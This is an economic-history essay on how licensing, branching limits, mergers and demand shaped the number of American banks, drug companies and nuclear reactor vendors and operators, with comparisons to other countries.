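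The failures of the early 1930s discredited banks with a single office, and the first drafts of the Banking Act of 1933 would have let banks branch across a state or trade area. Country bankers blocked this. The final Act gave banks in the Federal Reserve System only the branching rights that their states already allowed, so state legislatures kept control of branching. It also introduced federal deposit insurance, which made small banks safer for depositors and made branching seem less urgent. In 1935, more than 94% of American banks had no branches.

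Charter policy therefore lowered the number of banks by reducing entry, while branching limits raised it by reducing mergers. Suppose, for illustration, that charter policy kept out 150 banks a year and branching limits prevented 150 mergers a year. The number of banks would be the same as with neither rule, even though both had large effects. If branching limits had instead prevented 300 mergers a year, there would have been more banks than without regulation. The series is compatible with either case.

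### Why the number fell after 1984

The number of commercial banks has fallen every year since 1984, by only 45 in the first year but by 621 in 1988, more than 4% of the total. By 2017, about two-thirds of the banks that existed in the mid-1980s were gone.

The Comptroller had relaxed his policy on new national banks in 1980, so national charters were unusually easy to get when the number of banks began to fall. Stricter chartering therefore cannot explain the start of this decline.

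States and Congress were also removing restrictions on existing banks. In 1978 Maine became the first state to admit banks from other states. During the 1980s, other states made reciprocal agreements that let banks in one state buy banks in the other. Congress extended interstate banking to the whole country with the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994. Mergers between healthy banks increased from the late 1970s until 1998, and the Mercatus Center finds that they account for more of the change in the number of banks than failures or new charters do. Failures still mattered in some years, particularly during the savings and loan crisis that began in 1986. By 2017, fewer than 19% of banks had only one office.

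In a sense, barriers to entry in banking fell and the number of firms fell with them. A branching limit is a barrier to entry at the town level because it keeps out banks from elsewhere. Removing it can give the town's residents more banks to choose from while the national total shrinks, which fits Kroszner and Strahan's finding on local concentration.

Some of the mergers combined banks that already had the same owner. A holding company, a parent firm that owns banks, could own several with separate charters, each counted as a bank. If it turned its ten banks into one bank with ten branches, the count fell by nine although the owner was the same. Such mergers explain only part of the decline, because the number of parent companies has been falling too. The Mercatus Center's *Historical Perspectives on the Number of Banks* notes this second decline.

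The timing fits the repeal of branching limits well, but other changes were under way. Computers and cash machines probably made it cheaper to run a large network of offices, and might have led to a wave of mergers whenever the law permitted one. If so, the old limits had been holding back a shakeout like those in the unlicensed industries of the previous section. Canada let its banks branch nationwide and had only a handful of large ones, so a high number of banks was not inevitable.

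The Mercatus Center concludes that the puzzle is why America had so many banks in the past rather than why it has so few now. This view is reasonable with regard to financial stability, since so many of the small banks failed, but it doesn't settle whether the present number is right for borrowers. Many policymakers worry about the loss of small banks because they consider them important lenders to small businesses, although small banks' share of that lending has been declining.

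The number of banks is still a poor guide to how assets are distributed among them. At the end of 2025, the FDIC classed four institutions as international banks and 945 as agricultural banks. The four international banks held $6.1 trillion in assets, about 24% of the industry's total, while the agricultural banks held $317 billion, just over 1%. Merging all the agricultural banks into one would reduce the number of insured institutions by more than a fifth without changing the four international banks' share of assets.

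### New banks since 2008

Sanneh (2026) reports in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* that regulatory hurdles made it harder to start a bank after the 2008 financial crisis, but that the decline in new banks began long before then. Although applications have risen recently, the research Sanneh describes suggests that sharp deregulation would not return them to their pre-crisis level. If that forecast is correct, something besides the difficulty of getting permission is discouraging people from starting banks.

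Far more banks have recently disappeared than opened. The number of insured institutions fell by 151 in a year, from 4,487 at the end of 2024 to 4,336 at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Income and Expense*. The FDIC attributed the third-quarter drop of 42 to 38 mergers and four sales to institutions it does not insure. For the fourth quarter, American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending* lists 36 mergers, four sales to non-bank firms, two voluntary liquidations and one new bank. These changes add up to a fall of 41, two short of the published 43.

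Failures explain very little of this decline. Two insured banks failed in 2024, two in 2025, and seven in 2026 by 27 November, the most since 2017 (EconoTimes, 2026). But the total number of institutions fell by 131 in the first three quarters of 2026. The FDIC counted 4,278 in the first quarter (FDIC, 2026) and 4,238 in the second (FDIC, August 2026), and the total was 4,205 in the third.

Erebor Bank, one of a few unusual recent entrants, is a national bank in Columbus, Ohio, that aims to serve technology companies. It dates from 2026 and had $4.7 billion in assets by the middle of that year, according to EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026). Its capital ratio was about 39%, compared with a median of about 10% for banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion in assets. If entry had become expensive, one would expect newcomers to be this well funded, but new banks often start with a lot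 of capital relative to their loans, and a single case proves little.

Digital-asset companies, which deal in cryptocurrencies and similar products, have also sought national charters. Several have applied to become trust banks, which hold and manage customers' assets and usually do not take insured deposits. The FDIC's total excludes trust banks without deposit insurance. New charters for technology and digital-asset firms have not stopped the fall in the number of insured banks.

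In August 2026 the FDIC began offering faster decisions to qualified applicants, who can now get contingent approval within 120 days and then have a year to organise the bank before the final decision (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*). This should help organisers who struggle to raise money while they wait. The following month, the agency proposed new timelines for merger reviews (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). Because a typical quarter has dozens of mergers and hardly any new banks, quicker mergers could easily remove more banks than quicker charters add.

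## The number of drug companies since 1938

Drug companies are harder to count than modern American banks, which can be counted by their charters, because a drug company starts work years before it can get a product approved, and most never get an approval. The count therefore depends heavily on which companies are included. The number of firms that brought a new drug to the American market fell by more than half between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, while the largest companies' share of drug sales hardly changed. Since 2001, the number of companies worldwide with a drug in development has grown almost sixfold.

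### Larger firms without more concentration

In the early 1930s, drug companies did almost no research and sold much the same medicines, mostly without a prescription. *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin 1978) traces how new drugs and two changes in government policy transformed these companies. First, regulations under the 1938 drug law created a class of medicines that pharmacists could sell only on a doctor's prescription. Second, the Patent Office began to accept patents on antibiotics after the Second World War.

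Nobody could patent penicillin itself, because scientists had described it before they appreciated its medical value. Nineteen American companies made it in 1944, and the five largest accounted for 88% of the output. By 1950 those five made only 43%, and the price had fallen to $282 a pound, from $3,955 in 1945. Firms already had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, so this requirement alone did not prevent vigorous competition. Many penicillin makers later left the market in one of the shakeouts that Klepper and Simons studied.

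Lederle, Parke Davis and Pfizer each introduced a patented antibiotic between 1948 and 1950, and at first each kept production to itself. They could instead have licensed rivals to make the drugs and collected royalties. Temin explains why this was unattractive. Let p be the price, c the constant cost of making a unit, and e the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A monopolist earns the most when

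*(p − c)/p = 1/e*

Doctors choose prescription drugs but do not pay for them, so the price elasticity of demand tends to be low. If it is 1.25, the most profitable price is five times the cost. To earn as much from licensing, the patent holder would have to charge royalties of 80% of sales, which Temin thought might be impossible to collect. The companies instead made and marketed the drugs themselves. Pfizer's sales force grew from ten men in early 1950 to more than 300 by late 1951.

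Patents, then, did more than safety reviews to limit the number of firms making each of these antibiotics. But the industry as a whole did not become more concentrated. The four largest companies' share of sales stayed between 22% and 28% for two decades after 1947, and the eight largest companies' share fell from 44% in 1947 to 40% in 1968. *The Effects of a Government Investigation on Marketing Practices* (Beckman, 1968) also found that the shares of the top four, eight and twenty companies fell gradually from 1958 to 1966. *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin, 1979) concluded that firms had become much larger, but that the industry had not become more concentrated or more profitable relative to other industries.

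His explanation is that no single drug was central to the business. Eastman Kodak could dominate photography because it held a patent on the product that everyone wanted. In drugs, the breakthrough was a research method that nobody could patent, and different companies used it to find different medicines. Parke Davis got 45% of its 1960 sales from one antibiotic, while Smith Kline and French got a third of its sales from two related psychiatric drugs. Such leads did not last, either. *Market Structure and Drug Innovation*, a 2004 analysis, notes that companies with successful antidepressants or cholesterol drugs did not go on to lead the next class of treatments.

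### Fewer firms with new drugs after 1962

The numbers are very different for firms that introduced new chemical entities. Grabowski and Vernon (1977) counted these firms in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* over three five-year periods, the first of which ended just before Congress began to require proof of efficacy.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
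| Firms with at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Innovative output (millions) | $1,220 | $739 | $727 |
| Top four innovators' share of that output | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Four largest sellers' share of that output | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest sellers' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

"Innovative output" here is the total sales of the new drugs during their first three full years on the market. Suppose one firm introduces three drugs that each sell $1 million in that time, and another introduces one drug that sells $17 million. The first firm has three-quarters of the new drugs, but the second has 85% of the innovative output. Weighting by sales keeps trivial drugs from dominating the results, but it also favours companies with big sales forces, which can sell more of almost any drug.

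Some of the drop from 51 firms to 23 occurred because there were fewer new drugs, which would leave fewer firms with one even if nothing had hurt small firms in particular. Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 of the 51 firms had one drug each and the other 26 had eight each, for a total of 233. If each drug had the same chance of surviving a cut to 76, about 33 firms would still have at least one. The actual number was 23. Unless the drugs were spread even more unevenly than in this example, small innovators lost more than their share.

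The top four innovators' share has a similar weakness, because it counts whichever firms turned out to be most successful, and a few lucky drugs matter more when there are only 76 in total. The figures for the four largest sellers are more convincing, because Grabowski and Vernon chose these firms by their total sales. These firms' share of innovative output was close to their share of sales in the first two periods and then nearly doubled. In a statistical analysis of 51 firms, innovative output also rose in proportion to sales at first, but by 1967–71 it rose faster than sales among the largest companies. However, this change appears in only one five-year period, and two or three very successful drugs could account for much of it.

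Four companies could produce almost half of the innovation without gaining a larger share of the market because new drugs had become a small part of the business. Danzon and Keuffel cite figures showing that new drugs made up 20% of prescription drug sales in 1957–61 and only 5.5% in 1967–71. At the later level, if companies with 26% of the market account for 49% of new drug sales, their overall share rises by only about one percentage point. Even if innovation stayed this concentrated, sales would take many years to become equally concentrated.

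The starting figure of 51 firms for 1957–61 may also be too high. Grabowski and Vernon used the lists of Paul de Haen, who tracked new drugs commercially. He counted 360 new drugs between 1951 and 1962, but the FDA later reduced the total to 227. If the same proportion applied to 1957–61, there would have been about 147 new drugs instead of 233, and some of the 51 firms would probably drop out of the count too. There would still be a decline, but it would be considerably less steep.

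The firms that kept innovating were large abroad as well as at home. Eight companies produced more than 80% of innovative output in 1967–71. Each had factories in at least eight foreign countries, and seven had foreign sales of more than $100 million in 1970. Such companies could sell a drug overseas while they waited for American approval, and could screen drugs in foreign trials before paying for American ones. Of the 57 American-discovered drugs launched in Britain in 1960–62, 6 reached Americans later or not at all. In 1972–74, it was 18 of 28. A small firm could license its drug to a foreign company instead, but finding a partner and negotiating terms cost money. It is harder to establish how much of the fall in innovation the 1962 amendments caused, which requires comparison with countries that did not tighten their rules at the same time.

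### Mergers at the top and start-ups at the bottom

Sales did become more concentrated, but much later. The eight largest sellers' share had fallen to 36% in 1987, a quarter of a century after the amendments. It then rose to 54.2% by 2007, according to Comanor and Scherer's *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2012). Mergers are the obvious cause. The world's twelve largest drug companies went through 19 significant mergers and acquisitions between 1989 and 2011. In 2009, Pfizer bought Wyeth and Merck bought Schering-Plough. These four companies had accounted for 39% of research spending in 2008 by members of the main American trade association for drug makers.

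Costly approval may have contributed indirectly to the mergers. Industry leaders described them as a response to declining research productivity, and longer trials are one reason each new drug costs more to develop. But patents on important drugs were also expiring, and copies were taking sales away more quickly than before, so the timing of the mergers does not show that approval costs caused them.

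Comanor and Scherer worry about these mergers because they expect them to reduce the number of independent attempts to treat each disease. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. This is the same calculation as for catastrophic mistakes by AI developers, except that here a larger number is good. A merged company could continue all the attempts of its predecessors. But Comanor and Scherer found that at five leading American companies in 2009 and 2010, only about 15% of mid-stage trials involved a disease for which the same company was testing another drug.

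Mergers also account for most of the exits among successful drug developers. From 1950 to 2008, the FDA approved 1,222 new drugs from 261 organisations. Of these, 137 disappeared through mergers and acquisitions and only 19 through liquidation. Of the 105 that remained, 32 had existed for the whole period. Twenty-one companies produced half of the drugs, and about half of those companies no longer exist.

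Yet new companies kept replacing the ones that disappeared. From 2011 to 2017, 91 companies won approval for 250 new drugs, according to *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine*. That is slightly more drugs than in 1957–61, from nearly twice as many firms. The comparison is rough, because the later period is two years longer and the definitions of a new drug differ, but it suggests that the narrowing of the 1960s was not permanent. Many of the 91 companies were small, including 25 that were private and another 27 with a low stock-market value. These 52 companies accounted for about a quarter of the approvals.

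The biggest increase has been among companies that have not yet won any approval. Lloyd (2026), in the data company Citeline's *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, counted 7,057 companies worldwide with at least one drug in active development in January 2026, up from 1,198 in 2001. Of the 2026 total, 2,976 companies had only one drug. Roche, at the other extreme, was involved in 262.

The firm-count identity from the first section can be used to estimate how many companies left in 2025. Citeline counted 6,823 companies at the start of the year, and 496 new ones appeared during it. If none had left, there would have been 7,319, so about 262 must have failed, merged or stopped developing drugs. The entry rate was therefore about 7% and the departure rate about 4%. Some of the departures may have happened earlier, since Citeline spent part of 2025 clearing inactive drugs from its database.

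These counts depend on which companies are included. Leaving out companies that no longer develop their drugs themselves reduces Citeline's 2026 total to 6,652. Citeline counted 2,084 companies in 2009, while a broader count for the same year found more than 4,300 engaged in drug innovation. Only about 2% of the companies in the broader count had ever won approval for a new drug. If Citeline's figures are compared only with one another, the growth since 2001 is much too large to be explained by differences in definition.

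This growth is also worldwide, while the FDA controls sales only in the United States. In 2026, about 41% of the companies had their headquarters in the United States and 19% in China. Without approval requirements, there might have been even more companies. But the figures show that a long and expensive approval process does not necessarily leave an industry with only a handful of firms.

### How small companies live with a costly approval

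Danzon and Keuffel put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.3 billion in 2005, including the cost of failures and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Producing the evidence for an application costs far more than the application fee. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA charged just under $2 million to review an application with new clinical data. Companies would do some of this testing even if no law required it, so regulation accounts for only part of the $1.3 billion.

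Phase I trials examine a drug's safety in people, Phase II trials look for early signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. In research that Comanor and Scherer cite, about 21% of drugs that entered Phase I eventually won approval, and only about a third of those earned back the investment. A company with one drug at the start of Phase I therefore has roughly a 7% chance of developing a product that pays for itself.

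Few investors would give a new company $1.3 billion on those odds, but venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, can pay for one stage at a time and stop if the results are poor. Comanor and Scherer assume in one of their models that it costs $50 million to take a drug through Phase II and another $200 million to take it through Phase III. A start-up that sells its drug after a successful Phase II would therefore need only a fifth of the $250 million for both stages. It would also give up much of the eventual profit, because the buyer will pay less for a drug that might still fail.

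The large company may buy the whole start-up, or it may license the drug, which means paying for the right to develop and sell it. Because approval belongs to a product, a company can also transfer it later along with the rights to the drug. Small companies can therefore take part in the industry without becoming large. A bank's organisers can't develop part of a bank and then sell it to another company to finish.

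Large companies now depend heavily on these purchases. *Investigating the origins of recent pharmaceutical innovation* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) traced where the twenty largest companies got the 138 new drugs for which they won FDA approval between 2015 and 2021. The companies had invented 28% of the drugs themselves and obtained 65% from outside, including 56 drugs through mergers and acquisitions and 34 through licences. Biotech companies, defined in the study as those founded after 1976, invented 47% of the 138. Not all of the outside sources were small, since a large company can also acquire drugs by buying another large company.

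Counting approval holders therefore credits large firms with a lot of work that began elsewhere. It also leaves out the start-ups that disappeared before their drugs reached the market. If a large company buys a start-up with a promising drug in Phase II trials, the number of drug companies falls by one, even though the start-up has succeeded. Its investors may have funded it because they hoped for such a sale.

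Most of the thousands of small firms that have entered the industry do early research, while the heaviest spending is on late trials and marketing. Danzon and Keuffel argue that the entry of these firms shows that Sutton's model, in which leading firms try to outspend their rivals, does not apply to this industry. But the model could fail to describe early research and still describe late trials and marketing fairly well. The figures fit that possibility, with thousands of companies developing drugs while eight sellers had more than half of American sales in 2007.

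The arrangement also makes small companies dependent on their buyers. *Consolidation and Innovation* (Shepherd 2018) argues that mergers among large companies can help start-ups, because the merged companies buy more of their new drugs from outside. Shepherd notes that 2014 and 2015 were record years for both drug approvals and mergers. This is weak evidence, since the drugs approved in those years had mostly been in development for about a decade. Mergers also leave fewer bidders for each drug, which could lower the price a start-up receives and discourage investors from funding the next start-up.

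### Cheaper approval for copies

Generic drugs, which copy existing ones, show more directly how the cost of approval affects entry. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved under the 1962 rules generally had to supply its own evidence of safety and efficacy, even if millions of patients had already taken the original. Few copies could earn enough to pay for a second set of trials.

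The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 removed most of this cost. A generic maker now had to show that its product contained the same active ingredient and that the body absorbed it in the same way. The FDA could rely on the original company's trials for everything else. The Act also allowed generic makers to begin development before the patent expired, so they could start selling as soon as it ended. In exchange, companies with new drugs received up to five extra years of patent protection to make up for time spent in trials and FDA review. Generic makers also could not use a new drug's trial data for five years after its approval.

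In the formula for the number of firms, this is a large fall in F, the cost of entry. If customers spend 100 on a drug, there is room for two makers when entry costs 25 and ten when it costs 1. Danzon and Keuffel report that the Act increased the number of generic entrants, and that generic makers are more likely to enter when the original drug has large sales. Both findings fit the formula. Prices are lower where more generic makers compete.

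Generic drugs made up 17% of American prescriptions in 1980, 19% in 1984, 30% in 1990 and 80% in 2011. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 was one reason for the rise. Another was that every state repealed its laws that stopped pharmacists from substituting a generic for a branded drug, during the 1970s and 1980s. Substitution rose from 7.3% of eligible prescriptions in 1980 to 16% in 1984, before the Act could have had much effect. Insurers later began to pay pharmacies a fixed amount based on the price of a cheap generic, whichever version they dispensed, so pharmacies earned more by buying the cheapest one.

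We also cannot infer how many companies make generics from generics' larger share of prescriptions. Big pharmacy chains prefer suppliers with a wide range of products, which favours large manufacturers. Teva, an Israeli company, supplied 639 million American retail prescriptions in 2010, more than twice as many as Novartis, another large producer. A popular drug may have many makers even if the same few companies make most popular drugs.

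One part of the Act restricted entry for a time. To encourage challenges to weak patents, it granted 180 days as the only approved generic on the market to the first generic maker that defeated such a patent. Some brand-name drug companies paid that challenger to delay its launch. Because the 180 days had not begun, the FDA could not approve any other generic, so a single payment kept out every generic maker. Congress changed the rule in 2003 so that a challenger that waits too long loses its exclusive period.

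## The number of reactor suppliers and plant operators since 1954

Fourteen American companies tried to become reactor vendors in the first years of nuclear power, but by the mid-1960s only four were winning commercial orders. Meanwhile, the number of utilities with a nuclear plant built or under construction was rising towards 60. The utilities needed licences, whereas a vendor needs none to set up as a firm. However, nobody can build a vendor's reactor in the United States until the regulator accepts the design.

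### From fourteen vendors to four, and then two

Gillespie and colleagues list 14 companies. Eight worked on real reactors, including the four that later sold them commercially. The other six, among them Ford Instrument and General Dynamics, only proposed or offered designs. The count of 14 may be slightly too high because General Atomics, also listed, began as a division of General Dynamics.

These companies were trying very different reactor designs, cooled by liquid sodium, helium, heavy water or an organic liquid. By 1962, Americans were designing or building 53 power reactors, according to Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (2011). But the four companies that succeeded commercially all sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. General Electric's design boiled the water in the reactor itself. Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and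 Babcock & Wilcox kept the water under pressure and made steam in a separate loop.

The table shows how many unfinished reactors each company had in the spring of 1981. The figures are sums of entries in a table from *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a chapter of a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

| Vendor | Units on order or under construction, 1981 | Share | Later history of its reactor business |
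|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 40 | 37% | Sold to British Nuclear Fuels in 1999 and to Toshiba in 2006 |
| General Electric | 35 | 33% | Formed a joint venture with Hitachi after Toshiba bought Westinghouse |
| Combustion Engineering | 21 | 20% | Bought by the Swedish-Swiss group ABB in 1990, sold on in 2000 and absorbed into Westinghouse |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 11 | 10% | Fuel and services business absorbed by Framatome of France in 1992 |

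*Market Competition in the Nuclear Industry* (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2008) describes the sales and mergers that left two American reactor businesses, Westinghouse and General Electric. A Japanese company owned most of Westinghouse, which filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after heavy losses on four reactors in Georgia and South Carolina. Westinghouse has since had new owners.

None of the four vendors merged until 1990, fifteen years after reactor orders had dried up. They survived by serving existing customers, who needed fuel about every 18 months and many modifications after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the industry was shrinking well before the number of vendors fell. By the early 1980s, announced closures and consolidations had cut American capacity to supply nuclear plants by an estimated two-thirds.

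### From sixty operators to about twenty

Gillespie and colleagues counted 61 utilities that became the sole or majority owner of a nuclear plant. Of these, 31 had one reactor, 13 had two and 17 had three or more. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 59 principal owners in the early 1980s. Both figures exclude minority owners, of which there were many. More than 50 utilities supported a single demonstration plant at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

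Utilities entered nuclear power quickly. About 45 had ordered or built nuclear plants by late 1969, when Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the first reactor that a utility ordered without government aid, began operating. Few had relevant experience, and only six of 61 utilities acted as their own architect-engineer. There is little sign in these figures that licensing kept power companies out in the 1960s.

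By the mid-2020s, only about twenty companies operated commercial reactors in the United States. Some of the decline came from closures, but much of it came from mergers and sales. Electricity markets became more competitive in the 1990s, and a utility with one reactor could often sell it to a company that ran a fleet of them. The New York Power Authority, for example, sold its FitzPatrick plant to Entergy in 2000. Licensing did not cause this consolidation, though it could have slowed it, because a buyer needs the regulator's consent to take over a reactor licence.

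### Why so few vendors survived

The federal government paid for much of the early competition, then helped end it by withdrawing support from some designs. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission invited utilities and manufacturers to build demonstration plants, and offered them research, fuel and sometimes the reactor itself. Several of the alternatives to light-water reactors went badly. The organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, had only just started up in 1963, two years after its completion, when the Commission stopped supporting the design. The Commission gave up on the sodium-graphite design in 1964, after equipment failures at the reactor in Hallam, Nebraska. A sodium-cooled breeder reactor near Detroit, designed to produce more fuel than it used, had a core meltdown in 1966. Atomics International, which designed the Hallam and Piqua reactors, never sold a commercial power reactor.

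Military work gave some companies a head start. Westinghouse and General Electric operated the laboratories that developed reactors for the Navy's submarines, and Combustion Engineering built a naval prototype in Connecticut. The Commission then concentrated its research on light-water reactors, so the companies that knew this technology best benefited most from later public spending.

But the choice of light water explains only part of this. Allis-Chalmers built a light-water reactor at La Crosse, Wisconsin, that ran successfully for twenty years, yet the company sold no reactors outside the demonstration programme. There would also probably not have been 14 candidates without government support. The Commission spent about $12.7 billion, in 2010 dollars, on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors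 unless it limited their liability for accidents, which it did in 1957.

General Electric's pricing probably did more to keep other companies out. In 1963 it began to offer complete plants at a fixed price, under "turnkey" contracts that freed utilities from worrying about construction costs. Westinghouse soon followed. The two companies sold 14 plants this way and lost a lot of money on them. Gillespie and colleagues think other interested manufacturers could not have afforded such losses. After the offers ended in mid-1966, utilities ordered another 44 plants without fixed prices within a year and a half. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox won some of these orders with reactors based on the original Westinghouse design, but General Electric and Westinghouse kept their lead.

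These losses were in effect a cost of entry that no regulator had imposed. They resemble the spending in Sutton's theory, in which leading firms try to outspend one another as the market grows, except that here the firms lost money by charging low prices instead of spending it on research or advertising.

Utilities bought all of their commercial plants from this period between 1963 and 1975. They ordered nine more after 1975 but cancelled every one, and according to Vine they cancelled about 120 reactors altogether. Growth in demand for electricity also slowed, from about 7% a year to about 3%. In the formula for the number of firms, a market that shrinks by three-quarters has room for half as many firms, so four vendors would become two. The formula is far too simple for its match with the actual number to mean much, but it shows that a collapse in demand could have removed two of the four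 vendors even if licensing had cost nothing.

### How much of this was licensing?

Licensing could still have caused some of the collapse in demand. If safety rules make plants more expensive, utilities buy fewer of them, and vendors have less work to share. This effect would not look like a barrier to entry, since regulators would not have turned any vendor away.

Plants became more expensive. In 2010 dollars, excluding interest, the turnkey plants cost about $1,100 to $1,200 per kilowatt of capacity. Among the plants affected by the Three Mile Island accident, Westinghouse's averaged about $4,100 and General Electric's about $6,000. Plants completed after 1975 also took more than twice as long to build as earlier ones.

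It is much harder to say how much of the increase in costs came from regulation. In 1986 the federal Energy Information Administration attributed three-quarters of the increase to the use of more labour, materials, land and equipment, and the rest to financing, the rising prices of these inputs and longer construction. New safety rules can make a plant need more steel and labour, but so can a bigger and more complicated design, or an inexperienced owner. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the data cannot separate these causes.

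The requirements that followed Three Mile Island came four years after reactor orders had stopped, so they cannot have caused the stop, though they probably made a recovery less likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) only in the last year of the boom. Earlier tightening of the rules may have mattered more, because costs were already rising under the AEC.

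The combined effect of compliance costs and a lack of orders is easier to see among the makers of pumps, valves and other parts. Many of these firms held an "N-stamp", a certificate from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The NRC did not specifically require it, but some states did. Keeping one cost between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, mostly for staff and paperwork. One manufacturer told the Office of Technology Assessment that a valve it sold for about $300 cost $4,000 with the stamp. A firm could spread the annual cost over many valves when orders were plentiful, but over few when they were not. The number of American firms with N-stamps fell by 15 to 20% within about three years of 1979.

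A reactor vendor faces the same problem on a larger scale when it asks the NRC to approve a design. NuScale, an Oregon company with a small light-water reactor, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work developing the information for its application. It applied at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the rule certifying the design became final in early 2023, about six years after the application.

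The two large Westinghouse reactors that went into service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, so $500 million would be about 1.4% of that. It is about 5% of the $9.3 billion estimated cost of NuScale's first planned plant, in Idaho. A vendor would have to do much of the engineering even if no law required it, but it has to pay before it has sold anything, and it gets nothing back if customers never appear. NuScale's customers cancelled the Idaho plant in 2023, after the estimated cost rose and too few utilities signed up for the power.

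Approval by itself has not produced many plants. Before the financial crisis, utilities planned many new reactors, and at one point the NRC was reviewing applications for 28. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued licences to build and operate 14 of them. Utilities have completed two, both at Vogtle. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, abandoned them during construction, and construction of the other ten never began. Cheap natural gas, slow growth in demand and construction costs are better explanations than licensing for why these twelve were not completed, since their owners had already obtained licences. The length of the reviews may have contributed, though, because gas became much cheaper while some applicants were waiting.

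### Vendors in other countries

Most countries with different rules from America's did not keep more reactor vendors, which counts against the idea that American licensing was the main reason for the small number. NEI Magazine, a trade publication, noted in 2013 that about thirty years earlier nine countries had major reactor suppliers: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. *The European Nuclear Power Industry* (Forsberg, Norman and colleagues, 1993) reports that each major European country had its own vendor, technical standards and regulator.

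In Britain, up to five groups of engineering companies competed to build the first nuclear power stations in the 1950s. Their main customer, the state-owned electricity industry, did not order enough stations to keep them all busy. The government encouraged mergers, and by 1973 only one company remained, the National Nuclear Corporation. British law required the operator to hold a licence for each site and had no equivalent of American design certification.

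In France, the government authorised nuclear plants by decree, and the national utility, Électricité de France, bought them in long series. Framatome built reactors under a technology licence from Westinghouse, while a rival French group offered General Electric's boiling-water design. In 1975 the government dropped the rival design, which left Framatome as the only vendor. By the early 1990s, state-controlled companies and agencies owned most of Framatome. France had one vendor because the state wanted a single standard design, even while orders were plentiful and approvals fairly predictable.

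West Germany reached the same number of reactor suppliers without state ownership. The private companies Siemens and AEG combined their reactor businesses in 1969 to form Kraftwerk Union, which Siemens later took over. In 1989 Siemens and Framatome set up a joint venture to design and sell the next generation of European reactors, and in 2001 they merged their nuclear businesses. Forsberg and colleagues give falling demand and excess capacity as the main reasons for the joint venture, along with the common European market and the political effects of the Chernobyl accident. They compare reactors to airliners, which cost billions to develop and license no matter how many are sold, a cost that two companies pay only once if they share a design.

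Japan is an exception. Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi all supplied reactors there, using technology originally licensed from General Electric and Westinghouse. A country that keeps building reactors can evidently support three suppliers under strict licensing.

These comparisons suggest that nothing peculiar to American law was needed to produce a handful of vendors. But all of these countries required some form of permission to build a reactor, so the comparisons cannot show how many vendors there would have been without licensing.

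Differences between national rules probably reduce the number of vendors that compete in each country. The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that a vendor must adapt its design to local requirements, and often get it approved, before it has a realistic chance of an order. In an invented example, four equally strong vendors would each have to spend $200 million to qualify in a new country, where one of them will win all the orders. Each has a one-in-four chance, so it needs to expect a profit of at least $800 million if it wins. That is $40 million per reactor in a country that will buy twenty, but $400 million per reactor in a country that will buy two, where some of the vendors will stay away.

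The world market is less concentrated than national ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Regulators often start to worry above 1,800. The Nuclear Energy Agency calculated a score of 1,666 for the 434 large reactors operating or under construction worldwide in 2008. The score was 3,196 for the 27 planned American reactors whose owners had announced a vendor.

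New vendors have also appeared abroad. Companies in South Korea, India and China supplied nine of the 12 reactors that NEI Magazine listed as the latest additions to its performance tables in 2013. Korean designs developed from Combustion Engineering's technology and Indian designs from Canada's. The newcomers learned from established vendors and their home governments kept ordering reactors, so they overcame the lack of expertise and orders that had defeated most of the original American companies.

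American utilities cannot freely buy from every reactor supplier. Thomas (2019) expected Russian and Chinese vendors to win the vast majority of new orders worldwide, but noted that experienced Western regulators had not reviewed their designs. Selling a reactor abroad also generally requires a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two governments. The lack of design approval is a barrier to these vendors entering the American market, although politics would probably keep most of them out anyway.

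### The antitrust review

American reactor licensing once included an antitrust review. Section 105 of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to ask the Attorney General whether a proposed commercial licence would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. The Commission could then refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

For years the antitrust review had little effect because the Commission gave the early power reactors research and development licences, which the review did not cover. Small municipal utilities objected, fearing that large private companies would get cheap nuclear power, refuse to share it and drive them out of business. In 1970 Congress dropped the practical-value requirement, which opened the way to commercial licences, and set out a fuller antitrust review for new plants.

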